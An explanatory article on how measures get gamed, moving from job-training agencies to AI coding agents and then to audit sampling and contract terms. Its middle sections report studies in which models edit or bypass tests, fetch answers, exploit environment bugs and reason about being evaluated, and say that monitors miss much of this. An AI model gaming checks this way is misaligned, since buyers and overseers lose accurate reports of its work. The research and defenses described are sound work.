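Job-training agencies in the United States show how people respond to a measure tied to a date. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) studied a government program that paid agencies extra for meeting performance standards. The most important measure was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the agency formally closed their case. Agencies could choose any closing date within 90 days of the end of training.

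The agencies' best strategy was to close an employed trainee's case immediately and keep an unemployed trainee's case open until the trainee found work or the 90 days ran out. The agencies' records fit this strategy. In their summary of the study for *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), Courty and Marschke estimate that choosing when to close cases raised the reported employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%. The agencies could gain those 11.3 percentage points, about a fifth of the reported rate, without training anyone better.

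The end of the year offered another opportunity. Suppose the standard is 60%, an agency has closed 200 cases so far, and another 40 trainees have finished training without finding work. The agency can report these 40 now or carry them into next year:

| Employed so far | Cases closed now | Employment rate for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 150 of 200 (75%) | All 40 | 62.5%, still above the standard |
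| 130 of 200 (65%) | 16 | 60.2%, just above the standard |
| 110 of 200 (55%) | All 40 | 45.8%, but the agency had already missed the standard |

In the last row, the agency will miss this year's standard anyway, so it makes this year's result worse to make next year's look better. Courty and Marschke found the same pattern in the real records. Near the end of the year, agencies that were far above or far below the standard closed unemployed trainees' cases sooner than agencies close to it.

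The timing distorted the records and, Courty and Marschke conclude, also diverted the agencies' time and effort from training. Training raised earnings less at agencies that used these strategies more. That comparison alone doesn't prove that timing did the harm, because badly run agencies might also be keener to time their reports. But agencies were also more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the program year, and trainees who received training in June gained less from it.

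The government later measured employment three months after the case closed. This seems to have encouraged more intensive training, but it also gave agencies a reason to use quick fixes, such as travel allowances, to keep people in work until the new date. Courty describes the program's history as a loop in which officials set a measure, local managers learned to game it, and officials revised it, which sometimes allowed new gaming. Similarly, a support provider paid on a 72-hour rule has a reason to concentrate on the first 72 hours.

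### How often AI agents cheat on tests

Researchers can measure cheating directly by giving agents tasks with no honest way to pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests from two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions and not to change the tests, so any pass was a form of cheating.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench in which the researchers had changed one expected result, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On LiveCodeBench, which has smaller, self-contained problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one changed result. Newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the researchers saw less improvement among OpenAI's models.

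These rates don't show how often the models cheat on ordinary work, where they can often pass honestly, and the models are about a year old or more. But the problem has persisted. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models unseen problems in an environment designed to keep the answers from leaking. Nearly every model still tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui attributes this to a shortcut the models learned in training environments where answers did leak.

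*Countdown-Code* (2026) offers some support for that explanation. After training in a simple environment that allowed cheating, all the models it tested cheated more on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. In the worst case, 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were confirmed as cheating.

Cheating can make an evaluation almost impossible to interpret. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task prohibited. It detected this more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

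| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't think any of the three ways of scoring cheating gives a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, since a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

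A buyer should decide how to score cheating before seeing any results. When deciding whether to pay, the buyer should count a job the agent cheated on as a failure, because the work isn't done. To find out what the agent can do, the buyer has to close the loophole and run the task again.

Researchers can also compare an agent's results on tests it sees with its results on tests it doesn't. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 programs, from a small data reader to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden ones combined the same features as a real user would. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the pass rate on the hidden tests was lower. In runs with Claude Code, for example, it was lower by roughly 43 to 48 percentage points.

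Zhao and colleagues found the worst gaps on the largest programs. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. The gap that only one run in ten exceeded grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving agents more attempts didn't reliably help, because the extra work could go into passing visible tests without making the features work together.

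Failing hidden tests after passing visible ones doesn't by itself prove that an agent gamed the tests, as *Countdown-Code* points out. The agent may have tried honestly to combine the features and failed. Zhao and colleagues therefore use "reward hacking", their term for gaming the tests, too broadly when they apply it to the whole gap between visible and hidden test results. The buyer has bad code whether or not the agent gamed the tests, but a more capable agent might fix an honest failure, while gaming calls for better safeguards.

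### Signs of gaming

A cluster of failures just after the follow-up window closes is a warning sign. Suppose a provider starts charging for tickets that stay closed for 72 hours. In this invented example, the store compares how many customers returned per 1,000 closed tickets before and after the change:

| | Days 1–3 | Days 4–7 | Whole week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 74 | 47 | 121 |
| After | 32 | 79 | 111 |

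Failures within 72 hours fell by 57%, but failures over the week fell by only 8%. The agent may now be asking customers to wait four days before writing again, which would move some failures outside the 72-hour window. That advice could be honest if refunds take four days, so the store should check the payment records before accusing anyone of gaming the measure. Results that repeatedly land just above a target should also be checked, as should a buyer's rejections if they rise whenever its budget runs low.

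A proxy that rises while audited quality stays flat is stronger evidence of gaming. Suppose an agent closes 60% of its tickets in the first quarter and 75% in the third, but audits in both quarters find that it solved 45% of all its tickets. If every solved ticket was also closed, the share of closed tickets that were solved fell from 75% to 60%. With 200 audited tickets a quarter, each audit result has a margin of error of about seven points, so the audits can't reliably detect a small change in quality.

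Courty and Marschke propose a general version of this test in Heckman and colleagues' book. They compare how closely a measure tracks the real goal before and after the measure starts to count. If people game the measure, the correlation should fall. They found some evidence of this in the job-training program. A store can prepare for the test by recording a new measure for a few months before paying anyone based on it.

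In code, a new test that also passes on the unfixed program is a simple sign of trouble. *Merged, Not Measured* found many such tests, though not all are suspicious, because some only check that the old behavior still works. Zhong and colleagues ran their altered tests on unchanged code and removed any task whose tests passed.

Automated monitors can read the agent's record of its work, but they miss a lot of cheating. In Zhong and colleagues' study, LLM monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on the smaller LiveCodeBench problems but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks.

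Two weak signs can be convincing together. To find teachers who had altered their students' tests, the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for classes with both unexpected swings in scores and suspicious patterns of answers. A store could similarly prioritize tickets where the agent reported success without looking up the payment and the customer wrote again on day four.

A buyer can also plant impossible jobs, such as a refund for an order that doesn't exist, and count how often the agent reports success. The jobs have to look ordinary, since an agent may recognize a test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment, and warns that a sharp drop in visible misbehavior in future models could mean they have learned to evade detection.

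One detected case of cheating justifies a closer look at the agent's other work. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play word games in series of ten, with a hidden solution they could find in each game, and let them remember earlier games. Models that had cheated once were much more likely to cheat again. This may be partly because some runs were more prone to cheating from the start, but that is also a reason to inspect the rest of a run in which cheating is found.

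### Defenses and their costs

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero in Zhong and colleagues' experiments. It also lowered scores on the ordinary benchmark, probably because agents could no longer use the tests to find honest mistakes. A compromise is to show the agent the tests for each feature and hide the tests that combine features. For the pricing rule, the visible tests could check the four prices separately, while a hidden test follows a single $120 order from basket to refund. If the hidden test checks for requirements that aren't in the instructions, it will reject good work.

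Hidden tests take time to write and become less useful with reuse. Each time the agent learns that its work failed, it learns something about the test. Even with visible tests, allowing several submissions in Zhong and colleagues' study raised the cheating rate from 33% to 38%, though it also raised the average honest pass rate from 80% to 83%.

Another defense is to let the agent read the tests but not change them. This preserved the agents' honest performance and worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. It worked less well against models that cheated in other ways. In customer support, the equivalent is to keep the agent from changing any record that determines the bill. But a refund agent needs access to the payment system, so the store has to rely on a record the agent can't write, such as the bank's confirmation. Setting up separate permissions takes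 engineering time and can slow the work.

Clear instructions are easy to add, but their effect varies. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, telling GPT-5 to stop and explain any flawed test cut its cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On similar SWE-bench tasks, stricter instructions cut the rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the model end the task and ask for a person's help brought it down to 9%. The same option cut o3's rate from 49% to 12% but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. The option also slightly reduced performance on ordinary tasks, and a person has to answer the requests. A contract that pays nothing for a well-founded request for help would discourage the provider from offering this option.

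Auditing at random dates makes it harder for the provider to prepare for the check. If the store always checks on day 30, the provider gains by hiding problems until day 31. If the store instead picks a secret random date between day 10 and day 60 for each ticket, no single date is worth targeting. However, some accounts then stay open for two months. Tickets checked on day 60 have also had more time to fail than those checked on day 10, which the store can allow for with the Kaplan-Meier method. The store also has to decide how many tickets to audit and what to charge for a failure.

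Using several measures makes gaming harder when a trick that improves one makes another worse. For example, an agent that closes conversations early raises its resolution rate, but repeat contacts across all channels should rise too. The protection also depends on how the buyer combines the measures. Suppose the buyer scores tests and design from 0 to 10 each. If pay depends on the sum, work that scores 10 and 0 earns as much as work that scores 5 and 5. If pay depends on the lower score, the work with a 0 earns nothing, but a poorly measured design score then decides most of the pay. Collecting more measures also costs money.

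Adding or removing one measure can also have unexpected effects. The job-training program once penalized agencies for high costs. Officials dropped the cost measure because they thought it discouraged longer training. Agencies then offered more classroom vocational training, which was the longest and most expensive of the main types but turned out to raise earnings the least.

When the buyer can't measure an important part of the job well, it should tie less of the pay to the parts it can measure. For example, it could pay a provider mostly a flat fee, with a small bonus for closed tickets. This gives the provider less reason to work hard or improve, so the buyer needs another source of leverage, such as the option not to renew the contract. Car dealerships similarly give less weight to measures that distort managers' behavior and add bonuses based on a superior's judgment, according to research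 that Courty and Marschke summarize in Heckman and colleagues' book.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the parts of the job that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. The store could pay a provider for each working feature and pay an experienced developer a fixed fee to set the design. This works only if the developer can reject a feature that ignores the design, because every function the agent writes also involves design choices.

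The right response to gaming depends on the harm it does. If a provider only picks the best day to report and wastes nothing, the store can discount the figure. If the trick wastes effort or hurts customers, the store should remove the opportunity for it. If the provider does useful work but neglects something the measure leaves out, the store needs another measure or a person's judgment. Whenever the definition of a measure changes, as it did with Zendesk's new formula, new figures can't be compared with those from earlier months, so the store should calculate both versions for a while.

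## Deciding how much to inspect and when to pay

Most of these defenses depend on audits, which are closer and costlier inspections of selected cases after the routine check. A store that audits its provider has to decide how many tickets to inspect, how much a failed audit should cost the provider, and when to pay.

### How many cases to audit

The number of audits depends mostly on how precise the answer has to be. To estimate a failure rate $p$ to within a margin $e$, with 95% confidence, the store needs a random sample of about

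$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

For a failure rate near 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, that is 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.03², or about 384 cases. Halving the margin takes four times as many. The total number of tickets hardly matters. The store would need to audit about 363 tickets for a month with 6,500 and 382 for a year with 78,000. Sampling once for the whole year therefore means auditing about a twelfth as many tickets as sampling every month, but the store finds out about a problem much later.

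A small random sample can easily miss a rare but serious fault. Suppose the agent sends 1% of refunds to the wrong customer. The chance that a random sample of $n$ refunds contains no misdirected ones is $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% at 299 refunds. Even if all 299 went to the right customer, the true error rate could still be about 1%.

An audit can skip some steps of a job. In the model in *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026), AI carries out several steps in a row and a person verifies only the last one, so a longer chain needs less checking per step. For a refund, the auditor could look only at the bank's confirmation. But this works only if early mistakes show up in the final result. Mistakes in the pricing rule didn't show up, because all four prices were correct on the day of delivery.

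### Auditing doubtful and costly cases more often

A random sample spends most of its audits on tickets that are probably fine. The store can instead divide tickets into groups and audit some groups more heavily, as long as it corrects for this afterward. In this invented month, the doubtful tickets are those where the agent reported success without looking up the payment:

| | Doubtful | Routine |
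|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 500 | 6,000 |
| Audited at random | 200 | 200 |
| Failed the audit | 80 | 10 |
| Tickets that each audit stands for | 2.5 | 30 |

Of the 400 audited tickets, 90 failed, or 22.5%. This is much higher than the rate for the whole month because half the audits went to a small group with many failures. Scaling each group's result up to its full size, as with the sampled patches, gives 80 × 2.5 + 10 × 30 = 500 failures, or 7.7% of all tickets. This correction works only if every ticket has some chance of being audited and the store knows that chance, so no weighting can correct the result if an auditor picks tickets by instinct.

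Sampling doubtful cases more heavily finds more failures, but it doesn't always give a better estimate of the failure rate. The margin of error here is about 2.8 points, compared with 2.5 for a simple random sample of 400. The best split for that estimate gives each group a share of the audits proportional to its size times $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, where $f$ is the group's failure rate. That would be only 63 audits of doubtful tickets and 337 of routine ones, with a margin of 2.3 points.

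The best split changes if the store wants to estimate how much money it loses. Suppose a failure costs $100 in the doubtful group, which has the large refunds, and $5 in the routine group. Multiplying each group's figure by its cost per failure gives 316 audits of doubtful tickets and 84 of routine ones.

### A cheap check first, then a costly one

The store can also use a cheap check to choose which cases to put through a costly inspection. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies this arrangement for a buyer who can't see which model a provider runs, so the provider may secretly use a cheaper one than it promised. The buyer announces in advance which results of the cheap check will lead to an inspection and what it will pay for each result. The provider then chooses the most profitable model.

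In one of their examples, inspection uses up the entire gain. A good model costs the provider 1 to run and produces work worth 2 to the buyer, while a free model produces worthless work. The cheap check gives the same result for both, but an inspection, which costs 1, reveals which model did the work. Using the good model creates a gain of 2 − 1 = 1, but to get it the buyer has to spend 1 on the inspection and pay the provider 1 to cover its costs, which leaves nothing. The buyer would do just as well to pay nothing and accept worthless work. If the cheap check sometimes gave different results for the two models, the buyer could inspect less often and keep some of the gain.

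A computer can find the best contract quickly if the provider has only a few models to choose from or the evaluations have only a few possible results. It can also do so when the buyer wants the most expensive model and the two checks are independent, as when each tests the model on different random tasks. In that last case, the buyer needs to pay for at most one result of each check. Outside these cases, Saig and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Getting within a fixed factor of the best contract is also NP-hard. The difficulty is in choosing what to inspect, because each result of the cheap check may expose only some of the provider's shortcuts, and the buyer needs the cheapest set of inspections that together expose them all.

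The researchers then calculated the best contracts for two sets of benchmark data, without testing them on real providers. In the first, a provider could answer 805 prompts from AlpacaEval with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o. The cheap check was whether the answer had at least 250 characters. In the inspection, a person compared the answer with a reference answer, at $0.30 per comparison. The researchers assumed an answer that beat the reference was worth $2 to the buyer.

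Under the best contract, the buyer pays $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it. The buyer inspects every short answer and pays $0.47 if it beats the reference and nothing if it doesn't. GPT-4o gives a short answer 11% of the time, so inspection costs an average of about $0.03 per answer, compared with $0.30 if the buyer inspected every answer. The buyer's expected gain is $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract that doesn't adapt to the cheap check.

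That advantage depends on the assumed prices. It disappears if answers are worth so little that inspection is never worth its cost, or so much that the buyer should inspect everything. When the researchers redrew the prompts at random 100 times, the two-stage contract was better in about 90% of the draws and no worse in the rest. The calculation also assumes that the provider can change only the model. A provider that told its model to write shorter answers would qualify for the $0.47 payment more often, and the buyer would also have to pay for more inspections.

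The second data set covers bug fixes by six OpenAI models, of which GPT-5 was the best. The buyer tests two fixes, then decides whether to test more. If testing is cheap, it should continue when both fixes pass. If testing costs more, it should continue only when both fail, which happens less often than both passing because GPT-5 fixes 65% of the bugs. If testing is very expensive, it should stop after the first two. At one assumed price, the best plan was three tests in the first stage and 17 in the second. The researchers generated these results from each model's average success rate, as if every bug were equally hard.

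### How much the provider must stand to lose

Suppose that confirming card numbers and checking payments costs the provider $0.30 more per ticket than careless work. The store audits a random share $a$ of tickets, and a careless ticket that it audits costs the provider an amount $L$. Carelessness then saves $0.30 per ticket and costs $a \times L$ on average, so careful work pays if

$$a \times L \ge \$0.30$$

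If a failed audit costs the provider only that ticket's $0.99 fee, the store has to audit about 30% of tickets. If it costs the provider the fees for ten tickets, or $9.90, auditing 3% is enough. On a $6,435 invoice for 6,500 tickets, with audits at $2 each, the larger penalty cuts the cost of auditing from about $3,900 to $390.

By the same arithmetic, the store could audit one ticket in 1,000 and put $300 at stake. Saig and colleagues show that if nothing limits the payments, there may be no best contract. In their example with the good and the free model, a buyer who inspects one time in ten and pays 10 whenever it finds the good model keeps 90% of the gain. Inspecting one time in a hundred and paying 100 raises that to 99%, and the buyer can always do slightly better by inspecting less often and paying more. However, few providers would accept work that pays only one time in a hundred.

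A best contract does exist if inspection can only reduce the payment, or if the buyer can't commit to an inspection rate and so inspects only when it benefits from doing so. Random inspection can still save money under either limit, but perhaps not much. In one numerical example, it cut the buyer's total cost from 6.6 to 6.375 under the first limit and to 6.315 under the second.

The condition so far assumes that careless tickets always fail an audit and careful ones never do. In practice, careless work sometimes succeeds by luck and careful work sometimes fails. What deters the provider is the difference:

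$$a \times (f_{\text{careless}} - f_{\text{careful}}) \times L \ge \$0.30$$

Here each $f$ is the share of audited tickets that fail. If 40% of careless tickets and 10% of careful ones fail, the difference is 30 percentage points. The store then has to audit about 10% of tickets when $9.90 is at stake, but even auditing every ticket isn't quite enough when the stake is $0.99.

### When audits punish the wrong provider

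Reviewers' errors weaken deterrence in the same way, and they also take money from honest providers. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of careless tickets and wrongly fail 5% of careful ones. With $9.90 at stake, the store now has to audit 4% of tickets. A careful provider will fail about 13 of its 263 monthly audits and lose $130.

Rarer audits with larger penalties leave that average unchanged but make the loss in any one month depend much more on luck. If the store audits 0.4% of tickets and puts $99 at stake on each, an honest provider loses nothing in about a quarter of months and at least $297 in about one month in seven. A small provider may raise its price to cover that risk or turn the contract down.

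The store can reduce the harm by having a second auditor confirm every failure before it charges anyone. If the two auditors err independently, they wrongly fail only 0.25% of careful tickets, though they catch only 64% of careless ones. The store has to raise its audit rate slightly, to about 4.8%, but the honest provider's average loss falls from $130 to about $8 a month. The second audit costs little because only failed tickets need it.

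Penalties can also make people hold back good work. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, illustrate this with a stylized simulation in which one language model plays an employee who supervises a coding agent. Hidden tests decide whether each bug fix is correct. Under token billing, where the provider charges for the amount of text its model processes, the employee delivers everything. The researchers then applied a scheme called OutcomeShare to the same finished work. It gives the employee a bonus for each correct fix and a fine for approving a wrong one, set so that

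$$\text{audit probability} \times \text{fine} = \text{damage from a wrong fix}$$

The audit probability is the share of work audited multiplied by the chance that an audit catches a fault. Xu and colleagues prove that this fine makes a risk-neutral employee check as carefully as is best for everyone combined, provided the employee can pay it and checking changes nothing else.

The simulated employee has an inspection that is right 80% of the time, and it delivers a fix only if the expected bonus covers the expected fine. If a wrong fix does as much damage as a correct fix is worth, a bonus of 40% of a correct fix's value leads the employee to deliver only fixes that are at least 71% likely to be correct. A 10% bonus raises that threshold to 91%.

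| What the employee delivers | Correct fixes per week | Wrong fixes per week |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 38.3 | 61.3 |
| Fixes at least 50% likely to be correct | 27.3 | 8.0 |
| OutcomeShare with a 40% bonus | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| OutcomeShare with a 10% bonus | 8.0 | 0.4 |

The version with a 40% bonus stops 95% of the wrong fixes, but also half of the correct ones. It turns the firm's weekly loss of $14,746 into a profit of $275, with a 95% interval from a loss of $1,176 to a profit of $2,161. The profit assumes that an hour of human work is worth $240, and the firm would lose money if it were worth less than about $215.

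In this model, the employee who approves the work pays the fine, and the researchers calculated responses to it from a formula. When they instead described fines of different sizes to the simulated employees, larger fines didn't steadily reduce the number of wrong fixes. The model still shows a likely drawback for a store that fines a provider for wrong answers, which is that the agent will probably pass more tickets to support workers, including some it would have solved.

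### Who carries the risk, and whose cash waits

A penalty deters only if the store can collect it. The main ways of paying differ in who bears the cost of a late failure and who has to wait for money:

| Arrangement | Who bears a late failure | Whose cash waits, and how long |
|---|---|---|
| Payment on delivery | The buyer | Nobody's |
| Holdback (the buyer keeps part of the price until a later date) | The provider, up to the amount kept back | The provider's, until the follow-up window closes |
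| Clawback (the provider returns money after a later failure) | The provider, if the buyer can collect | The buyer's, from payment until the refund |
| Warranty (the provider repairs faults free of charge for a set period) | The provider pays for repairs; the buyer bears the delay and other harm | The provider's, if it sets money aside for repairs until the warranty ends |
| Fixed fee | The buyer, until it can end the contract | The buyer's if it pays in advance, or the provider's if it bills afterward, for one billing period |

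Fin's deduction for returning customers works like a clawback, but it comes off the bill, so the store doesn't have to seek a refund from a provider that may dispute the claim or have gone out of business. A fixed fee also avoids refund claims, but it gives the provider less reason to work hard.

With a holdback, the store already has the money, but it has to hold back enough to deter careless work. A provider that does careless work on all 6,500 tickets saves $1,950. If the holdback is all it can lose, the holdback has to be at least that much, or 30% of the invoice. A 20% holdback of $1,287 would be too small, however often the store audits. The prospect of losing the contract can make up the difference if the provider expects to keep the customer for years.

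Holdbacks suit short follow-up windows. With a 14-day window and a 20% holdback on this invoice, the store holds back about $600 at any time. With a 90-day window on $10,000 of coding work a month, it would hold back $6,000. The pricing rule's fault took a year to appear, which is longer than any holdback could reasonably last. A warranty fits that case better, especially if it lasts until the store has changed the threshold once. The provider would then repair the refund calculator at its own cost, but the store would still bear the loss from the wrong refunds unless the contract covered them too.

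### How sellers book revenue they may have to return

A provider may object to some of these terms because they affect when it can report revenue. *Accounting for Outcome-Based Pricing in an Agentic AI Software Product*, a guide to the US rules by the accounting firm Deloitte, gives the example of a company that charges $1.25 for each supplier invoice its agent processes without human help. A transaction counts as successful only if, among other things, nobody reverses it for cause within an agreed window. The company books each fee when the transaction meets the contract's definition of success. Read literally, this means the company must wait for the window to close, so a 14-day window would delay revenue by 14 days.

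Terms that depend on a whole year's results are more awkward. In another of Deloitte's examples, the monthly fee depends on the share of eligible refund requests that the agent resolves:

| Success rate | Monthly fee |
|---|---|
| 80% or more | $18,000 |
| 70–79% | $15,000 |
| 60–69% | $12,000 |
| Below 60% | $0 |

If the rate resets each month, the seller books each month's fee once it knows the result. If the fee depends on the rate for the whole year, the seller has to estimate the total at the start, spread it over the year and keep updating it. The estimate can include only revenue that the seller probably won't have to reverse. A buyer can therefore make a deal easier to accept by settling accounts every month. But this scale also gives the seller a strong reason to game the count, since falling from 60% to 59% costs it $12,000.

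Deloitte also stresses that the contract needs clear and measurable criteria for success. Without them, the seller may have to estimate its fees in advance even if it charges for each outcome separately. The seller's accountants therefore have a reason, as the buyer does, to want success defined precisely.

### When the buyer can leave early

Payment for results can fail if the buyer can stop at any time. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows this for a provider that can secretly switch between a good model and a cheap one. In the benchmark data it uses, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeds on 61% of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 50%, but Opus costs 3.4 times as much to run.

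Suppose the buyer pays for each success and leaves after the first, perhaps because they need only one hard problem solved. The provider then earns one payment whichever model it uses. Opus needs fewer attempts, but each success still costs the provider about 2.8 times as much as with Sonnet, so the provider prefers Sonnet.

The buyer could instead pay only if every task succeeds. For a contract of fixed length, this has the lowest expected cost of any way to give the provider a reason to use the good model. But if the buyer leaves after the first failure, the contract always ends with a failure on record, so the provider is never paid and uses the cheaper model.

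Velasevic and colleagues find the contract that works for every exit rule with the smallest maximum payment. When the buyer leaves, it calculates how likely the cheap model was to produce the record of successes and failures, compared with the good model:

$$M = \left(\frac{0.50}{0.61}\right)^{\text{successes}} \times \left(\frac{0.50}{0.39}\right)^{\text{failures}}$$

It pays a fixed sum if $M$ is at most 1, which means the record doesn't favor the cheap model. The provider earns the sum after two successes and one failure, when $M$ is 0.86, but not after one success and one failure, when $M$ is 1.05. The sum has to be large enough to make the good model worthwhile for the provider even under the exit rule that weakens its incentives most.

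This cutoff is harsh on honest providers. Opus fails its first task 39% of the time, and the provider earns nothing if the buyer leaves then. The buyer can protect honest providers better by paying unless $M$ exceeds a higher cutoff. With a cutoff of 20, a provider that uses the good model has at most a 1 in 20 chance of losing the payment, no matter when the buyer leaves. But a provider that uses the cheap model would also be paid most of the time. Even if every task fails, $M$ doesn't pass 20 until the thirteenth, so the cutoff can't deter anyone in a shorter contract. Where a higher cutoff does deter providers from using the cheap model, the buyer has to offer a larger payment.

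The method assumes that the buyer knows both success rates and has the power to set the terms. A buyer who knows only the promised rate can give honest providers the same protection by using a similar score that rises after each failure and falls after each success. A contract designed to deter providers from using one cheap model may not deter them from using another. For ordinary support contracts, a simpler precaution is to continue audits and holdbacks after the buyer cancels. Otherwise the provider has little reason to take care over the last tickets.

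### Settling a disputed invoice

Suppose the provider bills 6,500 resolutions at $0.99 and the store believes that many of them failed. Arguing over each ticket would cost far more than the tickets are worth. The two sides can instead agree in the contract to settle disputes with a sample:

1. Wait until the follow-up window has closed for every ticket on the invoice, then fix the list. Remove tickets that the provider has already refunded, so that the store doesn't recover the same money twice.
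2. Draw 400 tickets together. Each side writes down a secret number, the two exchange sealed copies and then open them, and the sum becomes the starting point for a public random-number program. Neither side can then choose the sample.
3. Hide who disputes what from the reviewers, and mix in some tickets that the provider didn't bill.
4. Have two reviewers grade each ticket separately against the contract's definition of an outcome, with a third for cases on which they disagree.
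5. Apply the sample's failure rate to the whole invoice. Tickets for which the evidence is missing count in whatever way the contract specified beforehand.

If 48 of the 400 tickets fail, the estimated failure rate is 12% and the store deducts 12% of $6,435, or about $772. The margin of error is about 3 points, so the true amount could plausibly be about $200 higher or lower. Deducting the estimated amount is fair to both sides over many disputes. Deducting only what the store can prove beyond the margin of error would favor the provider every time. If the price already allows for 5% failures, the store should deduct only the other 7%, or about $450.

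The procedure can cost more than the amount in dispute. If 400 tickets need an average of 2.32 reviews each, as in the earlier example of reviewers who are right 80% of the time, and a review takes five minutes at $30 an hour, grading costs $2,320, three times one month's deduction. Grading only 100 tickets would cost $580, but the margin of error would double to about 6 points. It is better to draw the 400 tickets from a whole year's invoices. With the same number of tickets each month and the same failure rate, the deduction would be about $9,270 and grading would still cost $2,320.
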